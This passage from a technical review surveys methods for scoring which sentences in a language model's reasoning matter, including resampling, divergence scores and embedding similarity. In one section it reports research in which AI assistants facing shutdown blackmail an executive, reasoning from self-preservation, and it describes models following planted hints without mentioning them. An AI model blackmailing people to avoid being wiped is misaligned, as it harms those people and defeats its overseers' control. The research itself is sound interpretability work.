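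One of the problems in *Thought Anchors* shows why the filter is necessary. The model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 has only three binary digits. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal, and the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements the model wrote at this point. Two led to 19, and one of those, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", repeats the original idea. Counting it as an ablation would make sentence 13 look less important than it is.

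Earlier researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately. This method gives calculations the highest scores. A plan can't improve a forced answer until the model has carried out the plan, so the calculation gets the credit even if the plan made it inevitable. Resampling lets the model finish reasoning, so a plan's score can include its effect on later steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) still forces early answers, but it averages over the whole text to measure whether the reasoning matters at all, so the misplaced credit is less of a problem.

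Resampling takes a lot of computation. A 144-sentence reasoning trace needs about 14,400 rollouts, even when neighbouring sentences share them. The rollouts that keep sentence 12 can also serve as the ones that replace sentence 13, since both start between the two sentences. This sharing links the scores of neighbouring sentences. If the rollouts from one point happen to include unusually many correct answers, the sentence before that point seems to help and the sentence after it seems to do harm. KL divergence has no sign, so both can look more important than they are.

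### Effects on later sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also measure how much one sentence affects a later one. The score is the probability that the later sentence appears when the earlier one stays, minus the probability that it appears when a different sentence replaces the earlier one. A sentence counts as appearing if the most similar sentence in the rollout has a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

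Unlike the KL score, this score shows whether a sentence makes a later one more or less likely. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22.

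This measurement again uses the embedding, so embedding errors directly affect the score. A sentence about checking the 8s may well count as a match for one about checking the 4s. Long rollouts also have more chances to match by accident because they contain more sentences.

### Planning and backtracking sentences

The main experiment used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each problem, giving 20 traces averaging 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. Sentences that planned or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake"), scored higher on average than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

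R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern on the same problems. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test isn't very independent, since DeepSeek trained both models on the output of its larger model R1. Resampling can only detect an effect if the final answer varies, so the researchers had to avoid problems that the model always or never solved. The pattern may be different on those problems.

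As a check, Bogdan and colleagues compared the sentence-to-sentence scores with a measure based on attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. They blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how much the token probabilities in each later sentence changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.20 across the 20 traces and was positive in 19 of them. For sentences fewer than five apart, the average rose to 0.34.

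The researchers call these correlations substantial, given that the resampling scores are noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences. The agreement is clearly more than chance, but a correlation of 0.20 is too low to use one method to confirm the other's score for a particular sentence.

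A second attention measure, based on how much attention a sentence gets from much later ones, also ranks planning and uncertainty sentences high. It ranks self-checking sentences high too, although they had little effect on final answers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies this measure to another model and again finds many planning and self-reflective sentences near the top, which supports the attention result more than the resampling one.

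### When the removed content comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't stop the model from making the same point later. In the clinic example, the kidney reading is still in the prompt, so an assistant that first writes about something else may still bring up the reading. If it does, the advice stays the same and the original sentence seems unimportant.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses only the rollouts in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles the original sentence. It also measures resilience, the number of times a sentence has to be resampled before its content stops reappearing.

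The test used a scenario in which an AI assistant at a company learns that an executive will wipe it at 5pm and is having an affair. It drew on 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and a judge sorted the final responses into six classes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. All types of sentence seemed about equally important under the original score, but under the stricter one planning sentences stood out as more important, while self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001–0.003. Self-preservation was also the easiest content to remove in all four models, usually within one to four attempts.

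Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences probably rationalise the decision more than they cause it. They add that this null result comes from a method that doesn't look inside the model, so it can't settle whether self-preservation plays a role there.

The stricter filter has a serious drawback, because it selects rollouts by what happens after the ablation. Suppose the assistant's sentence is "I should advise against ibuprofen", and 90% of rollouts advise against it whether or not this sentence stays. Nearly all of those rollouts will contain a similar sentence. If the investigator keeps only the rollouts without one, almost all of what remains will allow ibuprofen, so the sentence gets a very high score even though writing it at that point made no difference.

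The same objection applies to the high score for planning, since a model is unlikely to blackmail anyone without first writing down a plan. Part of that score may therefore come from the filter. The low scores for self-preservation seem more trustworthy, because this kind of selection usually inflates scores and these stayed near zero.

### Replacements the model could have written itself

Many researchers edit a model's reasoning by inserting sentences of their own. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with sentences the model produced at the same point. Both kinds expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other thoughts that might prevent blackmail. To get the model's sentences, they resampled many candidates and chose those with the intended meaning.

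Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences from the same model's other traces mostly had near-zero effects on the blackmail rate. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail completely. The text the model generated next showed no response to 11.4% of the resampled sentences, compared with 24.5–27.6% of the others.

One explanation is that the model treats a sentence it didn't write as a mistake and ignores or corrects it. But the sentences also differ in how specific they are. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere, while the resampled "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular idea about who might have the executive's passcode. A specific objection may have more effect regardless of who writes it.

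The advantage was also much less clear in mathematics, where the model ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences and only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. However, the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect on the nearby text (3.84 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.49–3.59). Resampling is still the safer choice for an importance score because it compares the sentence with what the model would otherwise have written, whereas a weak effect from a handwritten replacement could mean that the model ignored it.

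### Sentences the model nearly always writes

If the model writes nearly the same sentence every time, the filter leaves few rollouts to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable when there are fewer than about ten usable replacements. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make the same criticism and derive a formula that shows where the problem comes from. Let s be the probability that the model writes the same sentence again. Then, for the probability of any one final answer,

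change with the filter = change without the filter / (1 − s)

In the clinic example, keeping the sentence raises the share of answers that advise against ibuprofen from 65% to 90%, a change of 25 percentage points. Half of the replacements say much the same as the original, so the filtered change is 25 / 0.5 = 50 points. The table gives the same result, since 90% − 40% = 50%. (The formula is exact for identical sentences. For near-copies, it assumes that they lead to the same answers as the original.)

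Suppose the model writes the sentence 98% of the time. A change of one percentage point without the filter becomes 50 points with it, and any chance error grows just as much. Only about two of the 100 rollouts are usable, and with two rollouts the measured share of each answer can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

A small sample also biases the KL score upwards, as it does the JSD and the energy distance. When there are two possible answers and the sentence has no effect, the average score is about 0.015 with 50 usable replacements and about 0.1 with five. This bias probably doesn't explain the high scores for planning sentences. They had many different replacements, while calculations had fewer, so the bias should have raised the scores for calculations more.

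Du and colleagues don't use the filter. Their score, which they call advantage, is the change in the probability of the original final answer, or 0.25 in the clinic example. A sentence that the model would almost certainly have written anyway gets an advantage near zero, even if the answer logically depends on it. They defend this result because such a sentence doesn't change which answer the model was already likely to reach.

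Advantage measures whether writing the sentence changed the likely outcome, while the filtered score estimates what would have happened if the model had written something else. The filtered score is often more useful for the clinic, but resampling estimates it poorly when the model is consistent. In that case, the investigator can remove the kidney reading from the prompt, which the model can't restore by itself.

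### Choosing the similarity threshold

Because the threshold is the median similarity, about half of all replacements count as different regardless of their content. If a model mostly paraphrases itself, many of the "different" replacements will still express the original idea, and if it mostly tries new ideas, the filter will discard many good ablations. A similarity of 0.8 also means different things for different embedding models, so an investigator can't simply reuse that threshold with another embedding model.

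*Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* filter with different embedding models, but each uses only one model and one threshold, so it isn't clear how much the rankings depend on these choices. An investigator who has stored the rollouts can check this with little compute by repeating the filter with other settings. Reading some of the replacements that pass the filter would also help.

### Problems with KL divergence

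KL divergence doesn't show which way the answers moved. If half of the rollouts without a sentence advise against ibuprofen, the score is 0.51 whether keeping the sentence raises that share to 90% or lowers it to 10%. Du and colleagues also point out that irrelevant answers can inflate the score. Suppose a maths model gets the right answer half of the time with or without a sentence. If the sentence only changes the shares of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, it scores 0.42 even though it has no effect on the probability of a correct answer.

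A worse problem arises when an answer occurs among the replacements but never in the rollouts that keep the sentence. If all 100 of those rollouts advise against ibuprofen and 30 of the 50 usable replacements allow it, the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite. The usual fix is to add a small amount to every count, but the score then depends on that amount. Adding 1 gives a score of about 2.1, and adding 0.01 gives about 4.9.

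Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, unlike KL divergence, but neither shows whether an answer became more or less likely. When only one outcome matters, the change in its probability is easier to interpret than either divergence. Macar and colleagues used this change to study how a model decides whether to interview a job candidate, because that decision is yes or no.

### Replications and the number of rollouts

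Du and colleagues repeated the search for important steps on a larger scale, with 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, ten responses to each, and three small Qwen3 models. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. About 2% of the smallest model's steps met this threshold, and even fewer did when the model used its longer "thinking" mode.

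The results only partly match those of Bogdan and colleagues. Expressions of uncertainty again ranked near the top in correct responses, but so did calculations in thinking mode, which is closer to the original experiment. In incorrect responses, the sentence stating the final answer was most often consequential, whereas it had the lowest scores in *Thought Anchors*. Du and colleagues used other models, split the text differently and didn't use KL divergence, so this isn't an exact replication. Still, the results suggest that the importance of backtracking generalizes better than the unimportance of calculation.

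Their statistics also show that scores for single sentences can be unreliable. In the worst case, a comparison with 50 rollouts on each side can reliably detect only changes of at least about 28 percentage points. By the same formula, 100 rollouts per side can detect a change of about 20 points, and detecting a change of 10 points requires nearly 400. When the researchers split their rollouts in half and tested each step separately, only 10–36% of the steps flagged in one half replicated in the other. Averages over many sentences of one type are much less affected by this noise.

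To get reliable results for single steps, Du and colleagues pool the rollouts of neighbouring steps and look for lasting jumps in the probability. Steps found this way were confirmed 97–99% of the time. But the method assumes the probability stays level between jumps. In simulations where the probability rose gradually over five steps, the method wrongly credited a single step in 81% of cases.

A model's answer can shift gradually as it reasons. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from increasingly long portions of that reasoning. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose slowly, with no single decisive sentence. A hint can therefore change the answer even when every sentence in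 the reasoning gets a low score.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) object in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that resampling describes everything the model might have written, while a user may want an explanation of the text they saw. Their method removes parts of that text and measures how the log-probabilities of later parts change, which takes roughly one model evaluation per part instead of 100 rollouts. On one set of maths problems, it did up to 15–30% better than the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*, depending on the model. They didn't compare it with resampling, so it isn't yet clear how much accuracy, if any, it loses by using less compute.

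Resampling also needs a final answer that the investigator can count. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) is designed to work without one on open-ended tasks and unfinished reasoning, but it requires access to the model's attention and probabilities.

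## Does embedding distance track the change that matters?

When there is no final answer to count, as in a paragraph of advice, many investigators still rely on the distance between embeddings. This measure is graded, and it is repeatable because an embedding model normally gives the same text the same numbers. It is also cheap and fast. Rauba and colleagues priced the embeddings for a study of 50,000 altered prompts at $2 to $13. In *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), comparing 1,000 pairs of radiology reports took 8.8 seconds with embeddings and 2,755.1 seconds with GREEN, a language model that looks for clinical errors.

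Rewording that preserves meaning also lowers embedding models' scores only modestly. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) had language models rewrite the texts in 19 English datasets. The average score of three embedding models fell from 70.5 to between 64.6 and 68.1, depending on the kind of rewrite and the model that wrote it. In an initial analysis, *PTEB* (2025) found larger drops when the paraphrases differed more from the original wording.

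To use embedding distance as an importance score, Rauba and colleagues also assume that if people find two pairs of answers equally similar, the distances between their embeddings are equal too. Critics doubt this. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023) had already called comparing outputs by semantic similarity "potentially too coarse" in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*. Critics usually complain that embeddings respond more to topic, style and length than to the claim a reader acts on. The evidence is good for topic but mixed for style and length.

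### Why an embedding can miss the advice

Embedding models mostly learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training pulls the two texts together and pushes other texts away. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, uses a typical training loss:

loss = −log [ exp(s(A, P) / τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D) / τ) ]

A is a text, P is its partner, s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over P and all the competing texts D. With τ = 0.05, a partner whose similarity to A is 0.5 higher than an unrelated text's contributes e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much to the sum. The loss is then close to zero. If the competing texts are about football and tax law, a model can reach this low loss by matching topics alone, and training does little to separate "take ibuprofen" from "avoid ibuprofen" unless the training data includes such pairs.

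*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to how text encoders learn words from context. "Take" and "avoid" occur in much the same sentences, so they get similar representations.

A long answer dilutes the difference further, because many embedding models average the vectors of all the tokens in a text. Suppose an answer has ten equally long sentences, whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The sentence with the advice is then reversed, and the new version has a similarity of 0.8 to the old one. The other nine sentences are unchanged, so the similarity of the whole answers is (9 + 0.8) / 10 = 0.98. Real sentences about ibuprofen have similar vectors, which would usually push the figure even higher.

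In a long sentence, a small change in emphasis can lower embedding similarity more than a negation does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 40-odd-word sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

Cosine similarity can also be high for texts that have little in common, because in some models all embeddings share a large component. If the shared part has length 3 and each text's own part has length 1 and is at right angles to it, two unrelated texts, whose own parts are at right angles to each other, have a similarity of 0.90. Two texts whose own parts have a similarity of 0.5 get 0.95. The scores keep the right order but fall in a narrow range, which causes more trouble for fixed thresholds than for rankings.

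*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) may be a case of this. Models' answers had cosine similarities above 99% although less than 8% of their wording overlapped, and two models that differed greatly in word overlap differed by only 0.31 percentage points in cosine similarity. The paper takes this as evidence of comparable understanding, but a squeezed scale would also produce these figures. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable with a given embedding model.

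### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, make the more fundamental objection that cosine similarity can change while a model's predictions stay the same. They study simple recommender systems, which give every user and every item an embedding and predict a user's interest from the dot product of the two. Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply the first number in every film's embedding by 3 and divide the first number in every user's embedding by 3, every prediction stays the same. But the two films' embeddings are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

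If the training objective depends only on the predictions, it gives no reason to prefer a similarity of 0 to one of 0.8. Steck and colleagues show that one common objective has this defect, and that in an extreme case a rescaling it permits makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. A second common objective, which penalises the size of the user and item embeddings separately, gives unique similarities, though not necessarily the most meaningful ones.

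The proof covers linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but they don't demonstrate them. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the freedom to rescale disappears if training keeps every embedding at length 1, as it does for many sentence-embedding models. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary choice has already affected their directions. (Bouhsine's proof misses some special cases. The two films above can be rescaled to a similarity of 0.5 while both keep the same length. With many varied items this is practically impossible.)

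Bouhsine seems right that when a model is trained on cosine similarity, like the one that uses Adeola's loss above, its similarities aren't arbitrary in Steck and colleagues' sense. But they depend on which pairs the model was trained to score as similar. If those pairs were matched by topic, a well-defined cosine can still be a poor measure of whether two answers give the same advice.

### Tests with altered facts and reversed instructions

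Adeola tested this on 8,327 texts, each paired with a near-copy that had one altered fact, such as a different name, number or direction, and a rewrite meant to keep every fact. F2LLM-v2-80M, a small embedding model, gave the altered copies an average similarity to the original of 0.9919, compared with 0.8269 for the rewrites. It placed the altered copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases.

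The comparison puts the rewrites at a disadvantage, because they averaged 574 words and the originals 116. Longer rewrites scored worse, but even in the quarter of cases with the least expansion, the altered copies were closer to the originals than the rewrites were, by 0.12 on average. Length therefore explains part of the result, but it isn't clear how much without rewrites of the original length.

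*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) has the best-designed test. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and restate it by replacing most of the words, so a test built from natural examples confounds changes in meaning with changes in wording. Frias therefore wrote four variants of each of 20 instructions and statements, one for each combination of same or opposite decision and similar or different wording.

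When Frias compared only close opposites with distant restatements, the AUC for telling them apart was 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal in those tests scored as more similar than every restatement. When Frias held shared wording fixed, the AUC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815 across nine configurations of seven embedding models. The two strongest models reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90 when separating complete reversals from paraphrases with equally similar wording. Some embeddings therefore register a reversal, but the effect of wording easily outweighs it.

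Frias also audited a working system that treated a similarity below 0.60 as a change of meaning. It caught none of 56 harmful edits, all of which scored at least 0.832. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The system did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on altered quantities, and somewhat better on negation. These sets of texts are small, largely written by language models and labelled by one annotator, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

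Other tests also find large differences between models. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or a harmless article into sentences, so that both edits added one word. GroNLP, a Dutch model, separated the two edits almost perfectly on short phrases, while embeddings from the older FastText moved less for "not" than for the article. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" had a similarity of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 in three embedding models.

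Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", checking whether the question was closer to an answer with 20% than to one with 5%. The average accuracy was 54%, against 50% for guessing. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 53.7% with ordinary whole numbers and 71.0% with single-digit percentages in one format. The test requires more than an importance score does, because the model has to work out which number satisfies the question. An embedding could change when a dose changes and still fail this test. In Prabhu and colleagues' radiology tests, Qwen3-Embedding-4B matched the correct side of the body in 66.1% of cases and the closer size in 52.1%.

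Most of these tests use near-copies, which makes them harder than many real comparisons. If removing the kidney reading reverses the clinic assistant's advice, the new answer will probably give different reasons and a dose instead of a warning. Adeola's results on SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs written by people, are more encouraging for such cases. With F2LLM-v2-80M, the average similarity was 0.52 when the first sentence implied the second and 0.30 when it contradicted it. A simple classifier that used the full embeddings told these two groups apart 87% of the time. The embeddings therefore seem to contain more information about contradiction than cosine similarity alone captures, although such classifiers can sometimes predict the label from the second sentence alone.

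### Comparison with human ratings and entailment models

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant human ratings, because its raters compared answers to the same prompt. Three people rated each of 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, and later for similarity of meaning and of form. The table gives the rank correlation of four automatic measures with the ratings for meaning.

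| Measure | Correlation with human ratings of meaning |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of whole answers (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 0.417 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching with the same model | 0.606 |
| BLEU | 0.538 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.525 |

BLEU counts short word sequences that two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. Both did better than the cosine between whole-answer embeddings. With only 90 pairs, though, the differences could partly be due to chance, and Qiu and colleagues say only that sentence matching was "numerically higher".

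The same study weakens the complaint about style. Across 500 pairs, embedding similarity had almost no correlation with similarity in length (0.075), use of lists (0.139) or use of headers (−0.020). Two other embedding models gave similar results. This seems to conflict with Adeola's finding that longer rewrites scored lower, but those rewrites were padded with rhetoric and scored with a much smaller embedding model. Layout alone may have little effect on a large model's embeddings, while the extra material that often comes with a new layout may have more.

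Entailment models seem better suited to detecting contradictions. Adeola cites a 2022 comparison by Babakov and colleagues in which an entailment-based measure best matched human judgments of whether a rewrite had kept the content. But in Frias's audit, an entailment model's AUC fell from 0.831 on the first set of instructions to 0.533 on a separately written one. Asking a language model for a general similarity rating, without specifying which differences matter, isn't a safe substitute either. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), Llama 3.1 still rated reports 8 out of 10 or higher for similarity after "back muscle spasm" was changed to "no back muscle spasm".

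### What happens when researchers change the measure

Rauba and colleagues checked how much DBPA, their test on sets of answers, depends on the similarity measure. They repeated the persona experiment with four embedding models, then with BLEU and three versions of ROUGE instead of embeddings. (ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs.) The daggers mark significance as before.

| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
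|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07††† | 0.07††† | 0.03††† | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.03††† | 0.03††† | 0.02††† | 0.40††† | 0.36††† | 0.31† | 0.28 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.19 | 0.05††† | 0.04††† | 0.02†† | 0.20 | 0.27† | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09††† | 0.08††† | 0.05††† | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.34†† | 0.26 |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36††† | 0.31††† | 0.23††† | 0.65††† | 0.37††† | 0.38††† | 0.26 |
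| Robot | 0.26† | 0.04††† | 0.04††† | 0.05††† | 0.30†† | 0.26† | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reviewer | 0.28† | 0.14††† | 0.13††† | 0.13††† | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Child | 0.33†† | 0.48††† | 0.41††† | 0.35††† | 0.66††† | 0.44††† | 0.49††† | 0.33††† |

"Child" has the highest score in every column, so the largest effect is robust. The other results vary more with the choice of measure. None of the medical roles has a significant effect with Ada, but all of them do with the other three embedding models. "Robot" ranks third with Ada but near the bottom with Jasper. "Reviewer" has a significant effect with every embedding model but with none of the word-overlap measures.

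The appendix describes the patterns across embeddings as quite consistent, while the main text calls the results generally sensitive to the embedding. The first description fits the largest effects, and the second fits significance and the smaller effects. The runs may also have differed in some way other than the embedding. Scores near 0.2 are typical of chance with Ada, so highly significant scores of 0.02 or 0.03 with Kalm are surprising.

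Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, used three encoders. Their method, Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS), rewords a prompt without changing its intent and measures the cosine distance between the answers. The ranking of models was similar with all three encoders. GPT-3.5 had one of the lowest average distances (0.42) and GPT-Neo the highest (0.65). But the heatmaps, which show which rewordings changed the answers most, differed between encoders. This is a problem for importance scores because they depend on comparisons within one model.

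Li and colleagues argue that because the encoders agree, the embeddings are unlikely to have created the pattern. The agreement is some evidence for this, but all three encoders belong to the Sentence-BERT family and could share the same weaknesses. Li and colleagues also describe PBSS as measuring how models say things, including tone and structure, whereas Rauba and colleagues use the same cosine to measure meaning.

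The study also shows how combining results across encoders can overstate significance. At the lower temperature, the two largest models didn't differ significantly with any of the encoders (p = 0.095, 0.24 and 0.11), but the combined test gave p = 0.010. The combined statistic is almost exactly the sum of the three separate ones, as one would expect if the test counted three encodings of the same answers as independent evidence.

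### The clinic example with published scores

The running example assumed a similarity of 0.65 when the missing kidney reading reverses the advice, and 0.55 when the missing formatting instruction turns three bullets into several paragraphs. No published test matches this pair exactly, but some come close:

| Change | Embedding model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| One altered fact in a near-copy (average) | F2LLM-v2-80M | 0.9919 |
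| Same facts in a much longer rewrite (average) | F2LLM-v2-80M | 0.8269 |
| "Withhold" becomes "administer" | nomic-embed-text-v1.5, shortened embedding | 0.9608 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because they come from the same model. The harmless rewrite has a cosine distance of 0.173, about 20 times the altered fact's 0.008. If the reversed answer were a near-copy of the original, the formatting instruction would easily rank first.

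The ranking is less certain if the reversed answer also gives new reasons and a dose. The order might change with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, whose similarity scores hardly varied with list formatting or answer length in Qiu and colleagues' data. The formatting instruction's high score in the example is most plausible if the longer answer also adds new material. A large score would be surprising if the assistant only removed the bullet points.

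### Remedies and their costs

Splitting answers into sentences or claims reduces dilution. Qiu and colleagues compare each sentence with its closest counterpart in the other answer, in both directions. For two ten-sentence answers, this requires 20 embeddings instead of two, which still takes little compute. Splitting answers into self-contained claims usually takes an extra language model call per answer. Matching alone can still pair "take ibuprofen" with "avoid ibuprofen" and give them a high similarity score. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) therefore uses cosine similarity only to find the matching claim, then checks separately for negation.

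An investigator who knows which claim matters can embed only the final recommendation. *SMILE* (2025) describes how a verbose answer can mislead similarity measures when its only relevant part is "yes". In the ten-sentence example above, comparing only the advice gives a distance of 0.2 instead of 0.02. But the investigator has to extract the recommendation reliably and will miss changes elsewhere, as would a judge with narrow instructions. The negation problem also affects short texts, as the tumour example shows. Sorting the extracted recommendation into categories may be simpler than embedding it, and *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* recommends categories for negated and uncertain findings.

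Using several encoders takes little extra work, since the answers can be reused. It is a good way to find rankings that depend on one encoder, provided the investigator reports the results side by side rather than pooling them as if they were new data. Agreement between encoders doesn't prove that they are right. Picking the encoder that did best on an earlier test may not help either. When Frias put one of the strongest encoders into the audited system, it did no better than chance on two other sets of texts.

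Retraining the embedding model is expensive, and the results so far are mixed. Adeola's retrained model placed the faithful rewrite closer in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%, but it became worse at recognising entailment and contradiction. Prabhu and colleagues trained on well over a million radiology reports and got nearly perfect results on synthetic tests of details such as side and size, but their model's cosine similarity still agreed less with radiologists than GREEN did (rank correlations of 0.336 and 0.445, respectively).

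The most useful remedy is to check the measure against people's labels for the specific task. For the clinic, people would read pairs of answers and record whether the advice about ibuprofen is the same. The pairs should include reversed advice in the same layout and the same advice in a new layout, because a random sample may contain few of either. The investigator can then calculate an AUC for how well distance separates pairs with different advice from pairs with the same advice. If the AUC is near 0.5, distance is useless for this purpose.

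Labelling the pairs mainly takes people's time. Qiu and colleagues collected 540 sets of ratings for 90 pairs, and a smaller set leaves a lot of uncertainty. Frias's best AUC of 0.90 came from ten reversals and ten paraphrases, with a confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00. Some of the labelled pairs should also come from different patients' questions than those used to choose the encoder or threshold. Frias tried to correct the cosine for shared wording and got a balanced accuracy of 75% on one set of texts, but only 53% on a set written separately.

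## What should count as noise?

Even if a distance tracks the advice well, a shift of 0.15 means little until the investigator knows how large a shift would come from ablating a component that doesn't matter. Investigators usually estimate this by repeating the original prompt and measuring the shift between the two sets of answers. This shift is the noise floor, and an ablation counts as having an effect only if its shift is clearly larger. Rauba and colleagues base their permutation test on this comparison.

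Yang and colleagues object that comparing an ablation with repeat runs makes it too easy for a component to count as important. Almost any edit shifts the response distribution a little, so with enough sampled answers almost every component will seem to matter. They prefer to compare the ablation with placebo edits, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning.

The right baseline depends on the question. Repeat runs are enough for someone who wants to know whether deleting the patient's name from the clinic's prompt will change the answers. Someone who claims that the assistant relies on patients' names also needs placebo edits, because any other edit of that size might have changed the answers as much. In practice, each side has also used the other's baseline. Rauba and colleagues used harmless control edits to estimate false alarms in their cardiovascular study, and Yang and colleagues ran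 a repeat-run test alongside their own.

### Where the variation comes from

The noise floor from random sampling depends heavily on what the investigator measures. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, about 99% of the answers were distinct for both models, counting any difference in wording. But when *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, the success rate was close to 96% every time, and for 33 of 43 requirements the model wrote the same number of valid test cases in each run.

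Numerical differences are a subtler source of noise. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the last digits of the total. Servers process many users' prompts together in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore get different answers at temperature 0, depending on what other people are sending at the time.

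Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which one run put "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers can differ from that token on. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, which is less serious than it sounds because the competition has only 30 problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones removed the variation on AIME and nearly all of it on MATH500.

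*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that numerical differences are negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. These differences will therefore hardly affect an assistant that is almost certain to advise against ibuprofen, but they may affect one that is undecided.

A hosted model can also change over time. Joshi and colleagues warn that providers may replace the model behind a name without announcing it. If the investigator samples the original prompt on Monday and the ablated one on Thursday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the ablation. The investigator can prevent this without any extra calls by mixing the calls for all versions of the prompt in random order, so that an update affects them all alike.

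The judge is another source of noise, since it is also a language model and may label the same answer differently if it judges it again. This inconsistency is separate from the judge's average error rates, which the section on judges corrects for. Judging some answers twice shows how often the labels change.

The last source is sensitivity to wording, and it is the one that separates the two baselines:

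| Source of variation | In repeat runs? | In placebo edits? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical differences | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to a hosted model | Yes, if the calls are mixed | Yes, if the calls are mixed |
| Inconsistent judge | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity to wording | No | Yes |

### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle the matter

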